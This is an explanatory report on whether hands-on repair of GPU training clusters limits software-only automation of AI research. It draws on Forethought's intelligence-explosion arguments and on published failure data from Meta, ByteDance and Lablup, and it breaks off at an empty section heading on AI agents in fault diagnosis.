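# Repair and operation of training clusters: does hands-on work limit software-only automation of AI research?

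## What is software-only automation of AI research, and where do technicians come in?

Software-only automation of AI research means that AI systems take over the cognitive work of improving AI, such as proposing ideas, writing code and interpreting experiments, while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI now measure how far their own research has moved towards this, and some analysts expect AI progress to become very fast if AI takes over all of this work. The machines used for the research break down, and while software can clear some faults, others need a technician, a person who does hands-on work in a data centre, to remove a part or replug a cable. Discussions of software-only automation rarely mention technicians, who may work for the AI company, a cloud provider or a contractor.

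### How a training cluster works

Companies train large AI models on graphics processing units, or GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. A server, or node, holds several GPUs, often eight. A training cluster consists of hundreds or thousands of nodes, plus the network, storage, power supply and cooling that they share.

In a large training run, all these GPUs usually train a single model in step, which is called synchronous training. Each group of GPUs takes a different slice of the training data, calculates how the model's internal numbers should change to fit that slice better, and sends the result over the network. The cluster averages the results, applies the same small change to every group's copy of the model, and starts the next step. No GPU can continue until it has the average, so one that hangs or fails can stop all the rest.

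This is why large clusters have trouble with parts that are individually quite reliable. Suppose that a GPU, together with its share of the cables and other components, fails once in five years on average. In a cluster of 16,000 GPUs something then fails about every two hours and forty-five minutes, which is not far from what Meta experienced while training its Llama 3 model, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. (An interruption is any event that stops a run, whether or not it involves a broken part.)

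Operators protect training runs from interruptions with checkpoints and spare nodes. A checkpoint is a copy of the training state from which a stopped run can resume. The training software saves one regularly, so an interruption loses only the work done since the last copy. Spare nodes are working machines that can replace ones that fail. With a recent checkpoint and a spare node, the run can restart before anybody touches the faulty machine. This restart is called job recovery. Physical repair, the hands-on work that returns the faulty machine to service, can happen later, but each unrepaired node leaves the cluster with one fewer spare.

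### The software intelligence explosion

Much of the argument about where software-only automation could lead goes back to the research organisation Forethought. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from a hypothetical AI system that can substitute for any remote research and development worker at a leading AI company. The word "remote" limits the claim to jobs that a person could do from a laptop at home. "Software" covers nearly everything except the hardware: the design of the model, the training algorithm, the data, and the prompts and tools that developers add around a finished model.

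A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress that comes from software improvements alone, on a constant amount of hardware. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Forethought estimates that a company that has just trained a leading model could therefore use the same machines to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. If these copies work on AI research, they find ways to make AI more efficient. The same machines can then run more copies, and the larger workforce finds the next improvement. However, research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out, which works against this acceleration.

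Forethought uses a toy model to show how progress could slow down or accelerate. A single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the first three doublings take two months, three months and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the intervals keep shrinking, and infinitely many doublings are mathematically possible within eight months, though physical limits would intervene long before that.

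The general version depends on *r*, the number of times software capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of capacity takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before it. At *r* = 0.7 each takes 35% longer, at *r* = 1 the pace is steady, and at *r* = 3 each takes only 63% as long. Forethought puts *r* at roughly 1 to 4 based on the history of algorithms, then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers made those historical gains while their supply of computing power was growing. Because that range includes the critical value of 1, a companion essay, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives about even odds that the software loop would accelerate by itself, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

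Nobody has yet automated AI research to the degree this argument assumes. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development but works fully autonomously in none of it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level request under human supervision, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, and the share in February was below 1%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from the same month, reports that the company now has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved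 at least one human intervention. Each company assessed its own progress, and OpenAI describes its methods as preliminary.

### What "constant hardware" assumes

Forethought holds hardware constant to make its case harder to prove. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often argue that new chips take a long time to design and manufacture, so Forethought assumes there are none and asks whether progress might accelerate anyway. It says hardware would probably keep growing in reality.

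The same assumption also makes the case easier in a way that gets less attention, because it keeps the stock of machines from shrinking as well as from growing. In the toy model, the hardware runs one researcher, then two, then four, and no machine ever fails. A real cluster stays constant only if somebody keeps replacing what breaks, and since many repairs use up a component, it also needs a small but steady supply of new parts.

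Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, describe a "software-only singularity" as ever-faster growth that comes from AI labour in software research while the compute input stays fixed. That input is a flow, measured for example in GPU-hours per month, and a failed GPU contributes nothing to it. Keeping the flow fixed therefore requires upkeep, though they don't discuss who would do it.

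Hardware faults would probably slow research more once AI does it, because they would reduce the AI workforce as well as the compute available for experiments. A rough estimate in the discussion under Greenblatt and Mallen's post is that today's AI researchers would work about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of their computing power. The estimate assumes that research output is proportional to compute to the power 0.4 times labour to the power 0.6. On this formula, a team of human researchers that lost a tenth of its GPUs would produce about 4% less. Automated researchers run on GPUs too, so if faults took out a tenth of the machines that run them and a tenth of those that run their experiments, both inputs would fall by a tenth and so would output. The exponents rest on guesses and a few poll questions, so the exact figures deserve little trust, though the direction seems sound.

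Forethought examines two physical limits at length: the number of experiments that a fixed stock of hardware can run in parallel, and the months it may take to train each new generation of model. The main text doesn't mention repair, but some of the workarounds it proposes for those two limits would also help with hardware failures. For instance, researchers could run small experiments and extrapolate to large systems, as OpenAI did when it predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. At the five-year failure rate assumed above, a run on 100 GPUs would have a fault about once every eighteen days. A research programme that relied on runs of that size would lose much less to each interruption, although broken machines would still pile up until someone fixed them.

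The companion essay's wider scheme also leaves out technicians. It separates three feedback loops by the jobs that AI would take over. In the software loop, AI replaces all AI researchers, such as "all technical staff" at OpenAI. In the chip-technology loop, it does the cognitive research work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the chip-production loop, robots take over the physical labour of building and running chip factories, including mining the raw materials. Replacing a faulty network card in a data centre fits none of these loops, because it doesn't improve algorithms or design or manufacture chips. Forethought calls its choice of exactly three loops "somewhat arbitrary", but the finer subdivisions in its appendix don't include maintenance either.

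Forethought is probably best read as assuming that the technicians stay, since its claim is about who does the research. AI could replace every researcher at a company without replacing anyone in its data centres. When Forethought writes of "humans completely cut out of the cycle", it means the cycle that turns research into better software. Software-only automation in this sense requires much less than self-sufficiency, in which AI systems and their machines could continue and multiply with no humans at all. But if the technicians stay, the automated researchers' work depends partly on how fast the technicians work, and the models don't account for that speed.

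### Classification and cause

People easily confuse the question of whether cluster repair is part of AI research and development, which is a matter of classification, with the causal question of whether it limits how fast automated research can go.

Existing definitions leave room for disagreement about whether repair work counts as AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI R&D as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". On a strict reading, this excludes swapping a failed GPU for an identical one, because the swap restores a machine to its earlier state without improving any system's capabilities.

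By contrast, a more detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), may include technicians' work. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations and their tasks, and the paper proposes an equivalent for AI research, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. One of its headings is "Hardware infrastructure operations", with the aim of keeping large clusters "healthy, well-utilized, and quickly recoverable". That description easily covers a program that spots faulty nodes and moves work off them, and it arguably also covers a technician replacing a part.

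The choice matters in practice because both companies already use parts of this scheme. OpenAI sorted its agents' work by Epoch AI's categories, and Anthropic rated Claude on the scheme's automation scale. If hands-on repair counts as research and development, a company whose AI did every desk job without supervision would still fall short of full automation until robots took over the repairs in its data centre. Otherwise, it could report 100% automation with its technicians working as before.

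Whether technicians count as AI researchers is a separate question from whether AI research could go on without them. Generating electricity is not AI research, yet research stops without power. Conversely, AI systems may not need to do everything that human researchers do. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo of key takeaways, which AI systems might skip if they have other ways to communicate.

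A cluster could also run longer without technicians than without electricity. A power cut stops it immediately, but if the technicians left, checkpoints and spare nodes would keep the training run going for a while, with losses growing as the spares ran out. How much research gets done in that time depends on how fast it moves. Forethought thinks the first AI systems capable of fully automating AI development could create dramatically more advanced ones "within months", and training a new leading model currently takes about three months, according to Forethought's companion essay. A slowly declining cluster could support an acceleration that finished in half a year, but one that took five years would need people or robots to keep the machines running.

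## What breaks during a large training run, and how often?

Meta published an unusually detailed record of the interruptions to the training of its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. It counted 466 interruptions over 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of them, for example to upgrade firmware, the low-level software inside hardware components. The other 419 were unexpected and occurred roughly once every three hours.

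### What stopped Llama 3

| Cause | Interruptions | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, not further specified | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Software bug | 54 | 12.9% |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 | 7.6% |
| GPU on-chip memory (SRAM) | 19 | 4.5% |
| GPU system processor | 17 | 4.1% |
| Network card | 7 | 1.7% |
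| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 | 1.7% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1.4% |
| GPU thermal interface or sensor | 6 | 1.4% |
| Drives, power supplies, chassis, expansion boards, CPUs and system memory | 14 | 3.3% |
| Software dependency | 2 | 0.5% |

The shares here are calculated from the counts, and one differs from Meta's table, which gives 30.1% for the 148 faulty GPUs. Meta's percentage is probably the mistake, because its counts add up to exactly 419 while its percentages add up to only about 95%. The same error affects the often-quoted figure that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the unexpected interruptions. By count, the six GPU categories, including silent data corruption, make up 268 of the 419, or 64%.

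Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware failures. Rabinovitsj, a Meta vice-president of engineering, puts hardware failures at 55.4% of interruptions in the slides *Resilient AI*, but does not say which interruptions the percentage is based on. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, cite Meta for a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, so it also counts software bugs and planned maintenance. Counting only the 78% of unexpected interruptions that Meta links to hardware gives an interval of about four hours.

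### How the interval shrinks with size

Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days takes about 21.2 million GPU-hours, so Llama 3's training had one unexpected interruption per 50,700 GPU-hours. Each GPU and its share of the surrounding equipment therefore stopped the run about once in 5.8 years. If Meta used fewer GPUs for part of the period, the true rate was somewhat higher. At that rate of one per 50,700 GPU-hours, a cluster of *N* GPUs would be interrupted every 50,700/*N* hours on average, which is two days for 1,000 GPUs, 30 minutes for 100,000 and three minutes for a million.

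This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that each GPU adds the same constant risk. The chance that a run on *N* GPUs lasts *t* hours without interruption is then e^(−*Nt*/50,700). A run on 100,000 GPUs would have a 37% chance of lasting half an hour without interruption and a 14% chance of lasting an hour. The calculation also assumes that software bugs cause more interruptions as the number of GPUs grows, although a bug in the training code might stop a small run as easily as a large one.

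*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months and 4 million jobs on two Meta research clusters with a total of about 24,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. The paper calculates failure rates from jobs on more than 128 GPUs, counting those in which a node failed or which crashed at about the time an automatic health check found a serious fault. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days (a node-day is one server running for one day) and the smaller one had 2.34. On the larger cluster, the time between failures was roughly inversely proportional to job size for jobs of 32 to 4,096 GPUs, as the formula predicts. Kokolis and colleagues extrapolated this to a failure every 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs and every 14 minutes at 131,072.

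The assumption of a constant failure rate was much less accurate. The larger cluster's monthly average varied between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 46 minutes in the best month and every seven minutes in the worst. A driver bug caused most of the failures in late 2023, before engineers fixed it, and a few nodes with bad network links raised the rate again in the summer of 2024. Some of the increases were probably not real, because each time operators added a health check, they detected failures that had previously gone unnoticed.

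Failures also cluster on particular machines. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 "lemon nodes", servers that kept failing because of problems that the normal health checks and repairs had not caught. These were only 1.2% of the larger cluster and 1.7% of the smaller one, yet removing such nodes cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14% to 4%. The scaling formula can still give the right average if a bigger cluster has the same proportion of bad nodes, but a team that removes bad machines can get a much lower rate than the formula predicts. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a smaller model, reports that targeting recurring problems lowered the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%.

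### Rates on other clusters

Older runs often failed more for their size. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that OPT-175B, an earlier Meta language model trained on 992 A100s, needed more than 105 restarts in about 60 days, or one every 14 hours. Per GPU, that is nearly four times the Llama 3 rate.

Meta later reported a lower interruption rate in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, while Llama 3's rate works out at 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computation, once the most common cause, fell to 7.4% of interruptions after engineers fixed specific failure modes and became quicker to isolate faulty GPUs. High-bandwidth memory was now the most common cause, with 155 of 678 interruptions, followed by devices on PCIe, the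 standard connection between components inside a server, with 122.

Data on Nvidia's newer B200 chips come from a much smaller cluster of 504 chips in 63 nodes, on which a group of mostly Korean companies trained a language model. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by Lablup, which supplied the cluster's management software, reports 17 failure events in 55 days. Five were faults in NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a node. With so few events, the underlying failure rate could be roughly 50% higher or lower than the observed one. Over much the same period, Lablup also counted 21 failures of individual nodes and 23 training runs that ended abnormally, so the total depends on what counts as a failure.

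The table below converts these figures to a common unit. The intervals in the last column are simple extrapolations, and the operators did not all count the same thing.

| Cluster | What the operator counted | GPU-hours per event | Implied interval at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 A100s | Restarts | 14,000 | 8 minutes |
| Meta's larger research cluster, about 16,000 A100s | Infrastructure failures | 30,000 | 18 minutes |
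| Lablup's cluster, 504 B200s | Failure events | 39,000 | 23 minutes |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 H100s | Unexpected interruptions | 51,000 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's smaller research cluster, about 8,000 A100s | Infrastructure failures | 82,000 | 49 minutes |
| Meta's later job, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions | 83,000 | 50 minutes |

Meta has since trained on clusters of around 100,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. Scaling up the failure rate from their own 32,000-GPU job would give 50 minutes, so something besides the number of GPUs must have raised the rate. The network may be one cause, because a cluster of that size spans several buildings and needs extra equipment to connect them. New machines may also have had more early faults. Lablup cites an independent estimate by Erben and colleagues of about 30 minutes.

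Individual parts are much more reliable than these intervals might suggest. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* quotes Alibaba's finding that 0.057% of the links between a server's network card and its nearest switch fail each month. At that rate, an average link would last almost 150 years, and a cluster with 100,000 of them would lose about two a day. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate of a failure rate nearly thirty times higher, in which each link fails once in five years and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first failure within half an hour.

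### Why published breakdowns disagree

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has published figures on the causes of its failures that look quite different from Meta's. One set comes from Minder, a system for detecting faulty machines in clusters of roughly 1,500 nodes. In Lablup's reproduction of the figures, hardware inside the servers accounts for 55.8% of failures. Most of these are memory errors detected by the GPUs' error-correcting code (ECC), which make up 38.9% of all failures. Software inside the servers accounts for another 28%, and machines that were unreachable over the network account for 6%.

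Wan and colleagues cover three months of ByteDance's whole training platform, with about 55,000 incidents across 778,135 jobs. GPU memory errors are only 0.3% of the incidents. The largest category, at 36.1%, is "CUDA error", a general failure message from Nvidia's programming platform. In another 17.3%, engineers had stopped a working job to change its code or data.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because Wan and colleagues sort incidents by symptom, and one symptom can have many causes. They traced the causes of some incidents from one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't, 41 came from the users' code and 21 from the infrastructure. Of 26 jobs that hung, 21 did so because of the infrastructure. "Infrastructure" includes software such as remote storage as well as physical parts, so these tables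 don't show how many components broke.

### Rack-scale machines

Newer systems could change how much hardware one fault takes out of service. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 links 72 GPUs into a single unit in a liquid-cooled rack, with 18 compute trays of four GPUs each and nine switch trays. Kokolis and colleagues predicted in 2024 that the GB300's predecessor, the GB200, would make the rack rather than the server the unit of repair.

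At the Llama 3 rate, each 72-GPU rack would cause an interruption about once a month, though that rate comes from older servers and may not apply to these racks. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that H100s have memory errors 3.2 times as often per GPU as A100s, so newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. If operators have to shut down a whole rack for a repair, they lose 72 GPUs, compared with eight for an older server. If they can pull out one compute tray while the rest keeps running, they lose only four.

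### Silent data corruption

Some faults cause silent data corruption, in which a chip calculates a wrong result and reports no error. Rabinovitsj gives the example of a processor that returns 0 for 1.1 to the power of 53, when the right answer is about 156.

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three physical origins of lasting faults: defects that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and gradual wear. Some of these defects appear only at certain temperatures or voltages, so a faulty chip can pass a test and then go wrong again under load. Because synchronous training averages the GPUs' results, one chip's wrong numbers can end up in every copy of the model.

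Detected cases of silent data corruption are fairly rare but take a long time to track down. Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to it, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models, as Tyagi and colleagues report. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions involved corrupted or invalid numbers, and engineers traced all of them to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, the only clue was that 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion in the model, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues needed over eight hours of stress tests to find the GPUs that caused one such error.

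Operators can count only the corruption they notice, and they may miss most of it. An obvious warning sign is a result that is infinite or not a number, such as zero divided by zero. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated permanent faults throughout a data-centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. Only 1.01% of the silent corruptions produced such a value, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers. Small errors can still grow into visible ones over a long run, so an alarm for invalid values would probably catch more than 1% in practice.

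Much of the corruption that goes undetected may do little harm. Tyagi and colleagues injected simulated faults into 7,664 training runs and found that models tolerate infrequent errors well, although faults in certain circuits or number formats could ruin a run even at moderate rates. Kokolis and colleagues say that silent corruption rarely led to complaints from researchers using Meta's clusters.

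### Slow nodes

A node can also keep working correctly but run too slowly. In synchronous training, one such node slows the entire run. Ferrero and colleagues list causes including chips that slow down when they overheat, errors on the connection to a network card, and optical links that degrade. They report that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, while those from faulty hardware can last much longer.

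Slow nodes are hard to find because they often produce no error code. Lablup's operators didn't measure the speed of each training step, so they noticed slow nodes only when one session ran more slowly than another. They then gave the suspected nodes small jobs to keep them out of the main run. Over 73 days and 224 training sessions, the three most frequently excluded nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions, compared with about 5% if exclusions had been spread evenly. These figures show where the operators saw trouble, but they don't measure how many machines were defective. Many exclusions were precautionary, and the scheduler always had to leave out some of the 63 nodes because the job needed only 60.

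Slowdowns are common, but hardware is often not the cause. Lablup cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs encountered nodes that had slowed down. In another, by Lin and colleagues, slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs, but the main causes were an uneven division of the work and pauses while software cleaned up its memory, neither of which a technician could fix.

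### Which faults need a technician?

Many hardware errors can be fixed in software, at least at first. When a GPU fails, Nvidia's driver usually reports a numbered error code, which operators use to choose a response. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (2026) lists common codes with their remedies. If a program has tried to reach an invalid memory address, restarting it is enough. After most uncorrectable memory errors, the operator resets the GPU. Code 79, which means that the server has lost contact with the GPU, requires a reboot or a repair. Lablup recommends a reboot for code 79 in one place and a call to the vendor's support team in another, so operators can't tell from the code alone whether someone has to open the machine.

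A reset can also clear an error without fixing its cause. One of Lablup's nodes failed on 20 October, again on 9 November with the same two error codes, and again on 29 November with a different one. A part can also wear out without producing an error code. GPUs have spare memory rows that replace defective ones, and one GPU in the cluster used up 254 of them in 55 days while correcting every error by itself. Then the server stopped detecting it, and the operators had it replaced.

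For Llama 3, Meta's categories leave the number of repairs wide open. Software bugs and dependencies, 56 interruptions in all, would hardly ever need hands. A further 21 involved network cards, drives, power supplies and other server parts, which a technician would normally have to replace or reseat. Even that isn't certain, since Salpekar and colleagues found that a firmware bug was behind many of the drive failures in Meta's later job. The remaining 342 could go either way. A "faulty GPU" may need replacing or only resetting, a network fault may lie in a cable or in a switch's software, and "unplanned maintenance" could mean almost anything. So somewhere between 5% and 87% of the interruptions led to physical repair, which is anything from one repair every two or three days to nearly seven a day. (Meta says that significant manual intervention was necessary only three times, but that concerns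 keeping the training run going, not mending the machines afterwards.)

Other evidence makes the extremes less likely. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware fails at a rate of 2–5% a month and that many of the failures need repair by the vendor. If the percentages refer to servers, a cluster the size of Llama 3's would have between one and four hardware failures a day. Many of the machines that fail repeatedly also seem to have physical faults. Among the lemon nodes on Meta's research clusters, about 82% of the root causes were in components such as GPUs, memory modules, PCIe connections and power supplies. One of Meta's two clusters had nearly three times the failure rate of the other, and its GPUs were swapped about three times as often, which suggests that interruptions and physical repairs tend to rise together.

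## Which steps of recovery are automatic, and which need hands?

On large training clusters, software handles most of the steps from a hardware fault to restarting the training run. Hands-on work usually comes later, if the faulty machine needs work that can't be done over the network. The table follows one failed GPU from its first error to its server's return to service. A "remote human" is an engineer working at a desk, possibly in another country.

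| Step | Who or what usually does it |
|---|---|
| Detect the error | Automatic |
| Find the faulty node | Automatic, or a remote human in hard cases |
| Remove the node from the pool | Automatic |
| Bring in a spare node | Automatic |
| Restart the run from a checkpoint | Automatic |
| Reset the GPU or reboot the server | Automatic or remote human |
| Update firmware or reinstall software | Automatic or remote human |
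| Open a repair ticket | Automatic |
| Reseat or replace the part | Hands-on |
| Send the old part back to the vendor | Hands-on |
| Stress-test the server | Automatic or remote human |
| Return the node to the pool | Automatic or remote human |

The training run normally waits only for the first five steps. If no spare node is free, it may also have to wait for the repair.

### Getting the run going again

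When a GPU stops responding to its server, Nvidia's driver writes error code 79 to the server's log, and monitoring software detects it. The ByteDance system that Wan and colleagues describe also continuously checks GPU temperatures, connection speeds and the use of spare memory rows, without adding work for the GPUs. When a check points clearly to one machine, as with a missing GPU or a failed disk, the system stops the run and removes that machine without further tests.

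Other faults are harder to trace to a machine. Of the 21 node failures on the B200 cluster that Lablup studied, only ten produced an error code that immediately identified the node and the time. The other eleven were four slowdowns, four failures of unknown cause and three GPU hardware failures without a code. Comparing nodes can help, since they all do the same work. In one case, the number of interrupt signals that the faulty node's processor handled every 30 seconds fell from about 300,000 to 100,000 or less, while the other nodes stayed steady. But Lablup collected 751 different measurements and found none that worked consistently across failures, and often nothing unusual happened until the error.

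If a ByteDance run crashes and no machine is clearly at fault, or if the run fails again after a restart, the system suspends training and tests the machines. Wan and colleagues argue that isolating a fault quickly and roughly is often better than pinpointing its cause, because GPU time is the most expensive resource in the cluster. A machine can therefore be removed from the run before anyone knows what is wrong with it, and diagnosed in detail afterwards.

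After the suspect machine is removed, a spare replaces it and the run resumes from the last checkpoint. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe this sequence in *LLM360 K2*. They trained a model on a fairly small cluster, using 480 A100 GPUs, and had hardware problems almost every week. Each time, they replaced the failed node with one from a backup pool and relaunched the job. A team can easily do this by hand once a week. At Llama 3's rate of interruptions, somebody would have had to do it about eight times a day, including at night.

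### Resets, reboots and error codes

The server that left the run still has a GPU that isn't working. Before anyone goes to the machine, software or a remote engineer tries the cheaper remedies. Lablup lists a first response for each error code that came up on its cluster:

| Code | Meaning | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Program tried to use an invalid memory address | Restart the program |
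| 43 | GPU stopped processing | Restart the program |
| 94 | Uncorrectable memory error, contained | Restart the program |
| 119 | GPU's system processor did not reply in time | Reset the GPU |
| 145, 149 | Fault in NVLink, the connection between GPUs | Reset the GPU |
| 79 | Server lost contact with the GPU | Reboot the node |

None of these responses needs a person at the machine, but the fixes don't always last. One of Lablup's nodes reported codes 145 and 149 twice on the same day, each time less than an hour into a training session. Automatic memory repair also has a fixed limit. Once a GPU has replaced eight rows in one memory bank because of uncorrectable errors, it raises a flag that means the GPU itself needs replacing.

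The codes can also guide what happens to the training run. Lablup's strategy is to retry on the same node after codes 31, 43 and 94, and to isolate the node and move the session to a spare after the others. However, Lablup lists choosing retries by error code as a future improvement, so it is unclear how much of this strategy Lablup used during the period it studied.

Facebook (2020), now Meta, described a similar escalation for its servers in general. A program called MachineChecker looked for hardware and connection failures on each server, and a second program tried to fix whatever it found. If that didn't work, a third could upgrade the firmware or the operating system's kernel, or reinstall the server's software. The system opened a ticket for a technician only after these steps had failed. Facebook could also limit how many servers were under repair at once, so that its services kept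 enough capacity. The account is old and doesn't cover training clusters, but it is unusually clear about how many remedies software tries before a technician gets involved.

### The hands-on repair

Ideally, the ticket names both the machine and the repair. Facebook found that some tickets were "undiagnosed", with no suggested repair, and others "misdiagnosed", with a suggestion that didn't work. Technicians then had to find the fault themselves, which took more labour and kept the server out of service for longer. This was especially common with new hardware and software, because engineers had not yet written rules for their failures. AI clusters tend to use the newest chips, so they probably have this problem more often than ordinary servers do.

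Facebook used a machine-learning model to predict the right repair from past repairs. When a reboot or firmware upgrade had a reasonable chance of working, the model could recommend trying that first, because it was quicker and required no physical work.

The technician may only need to restore a poor contact by taking a part out and pushing it back in, or by unplugging and replugging a cable. If that fails, the technician replaces the part. According to Meta's *Training large language models at scale* (2024), the most frequent failures on its AI clusters included GPUs that the server no longer detected, uncorrectable memory errors and faulty network cables. Missing GPUs and cable problems were more common early in a server's life, so a new cluster probably needs more hands-on work than a year-old one.

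Some faulty parts go back to the vendor. Meta tracks which memory chips keep producing errors and starts a return when the error rate passes the vendor's threshold. Software can apply that threshold, but someone still has to remove the part, pack it and fit another. The server doesn't have to wait for the vendor if the data centre has a replacement in stock.

A repaired server needs testing before it rejoins a large run. Meta runs three kinds of verification on its AI servers (Meta, 2024). Its scheduling system, OpsPlanner, takes servers out of production and puts them back, and can ensure they have the latest upgrades before they return. OpsPlanner handles a million operations a day, not all of them repairs. Meta's account of "maintaining" its clusters covers software and firmware but doesn't mention technicians.

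Intermittent faults are the hardest to test for. Meta (2025) describes running artificial workloads outside production to make these faults easier to reproduce. Meta also uses "sticky" status values, which keep a record of errors that last only a moment.

A repaired server may still not be able to rejoin the cluster. On Lablup's cluster, operators replaced some hardware without renewing its GPU licences, and the scheduling software rejected the affected nodes. The training job needed 60 nodes at once, so it couldn't start even though the machines worked. Lablup later switched to licences that aren't tied to particular hardware.

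### Three manual interventions in 54 days

Meta's count of three cases of "significant manual intervention" during 54 days of Llama 3's training covers only the work of keeping the run going. If software swaps a faulty node for a spare and restarts the job, the interruption counts as handled automatically, even if a technician later spends an afternoon replacing the GPU.

Technicians almost certainly made more than three repairs in that time, since 21 of the interruptions involved server parts that usually need hands-on work. Staff also did some remote work that Meta presumably didn't regard as significant. For example, engineers looked for slow nodes by investigating a shortlist of suspect connections their tools had picked out. Operators also sometimes stopped the run to change its settings or data.

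Meta doesn't explain what made an intervention significant or what happened on the three occasions. It also doesn't report how many servers left the cluster, how many worked again after a reset, how many GPUs technicians replaced, or how long the repairs took.

The count of three interventions is better evidence about job recovery than about repairs. By 2024, Meta had automated nearly all job recovery with conventional tools, such as automatic timeouts and detailed logs of communication between GPUs. So at least on this cluster, an AI researcher would have had little left to automate in restarting the run, apart from the few hard cases.

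### Lablup's automatic retries

Automatic recovery worked less well in Lablup's data. When a training session failed, Lablup's software waited about ten minutes and restarted it. Over 73 days this produced 12 "chains", each a series of attempts at the same task. Four of the 12 chains (33.3%) got training going again, while 13 of the 104 sessions that people started manually (12.5%) reached the training stage. Lablup describes the automatic success rate as 2.7 times higher.

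This comparison favors the software because a chain contains several attempts and a manual session only one, as Lablup acknowledges. The 12 chains included 61 retries. If each successful chain ended with one successful retry, 4 of the 61 worked, or about 7%, which is below the manual rate. But one chain failed 30 times in a row, and without those retries the rate is 4 of 31, or 13%, almost the same as for manual sessions. The data therefore provide little evidence that an automatic restart is more likely to work than a manual one.

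| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate as Lablup reports it | 4 of 12 chains (33.3%) | 13 of 104 sessions (12.5%) |
| Median wait before a restart | 11 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Median downtime when training resumed | 1.9 hours (4 cases) | 3.3 hours (17 cases) |

The software had the advantage of always being available. The wait before an automatic restart hardly varied, while manual restarts could come immediately or after more than seven hours. The longest downtime with manual recovery was 53 hours. Lablup attributes the long delays to failures at night and at weekends, when people couldn't respond straight away.

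The difference in median downtime is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only four automatic recoveries. The manual cases may also have been harder, with more faults that somebody had to investigate and fix before a restart could work. An automatic retry works only if the fault has cleared or the scheduler can avoid it, and three of the four successful chains needed just one retry.

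Lablup attributes the downtimes in two automatic episodes, 9.65 and 3.25 hours, to the missing licences. If these episodes were among the four recoveries, the median implies that the other two took about half an hour or less. In that case, the licensing mistake after a hardware replacement caused far more downtime than the restarts did.

Most of the eight failed chains had software or network problems that a restart couldn't solve. Lablup says they took up 2.7% of total training time. (It also gives this as 35 GPU-hours, but 2.7% of the 1,294 hours of training is 35 hours for the entire 480-GPU job, or nearly 17,000 GPU-hours.) Lablup suggests doubling the wait after each failed retry, and suggests that after code 79 the system stop retrying and alert the operators.

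### AI agents in fault diagnosis

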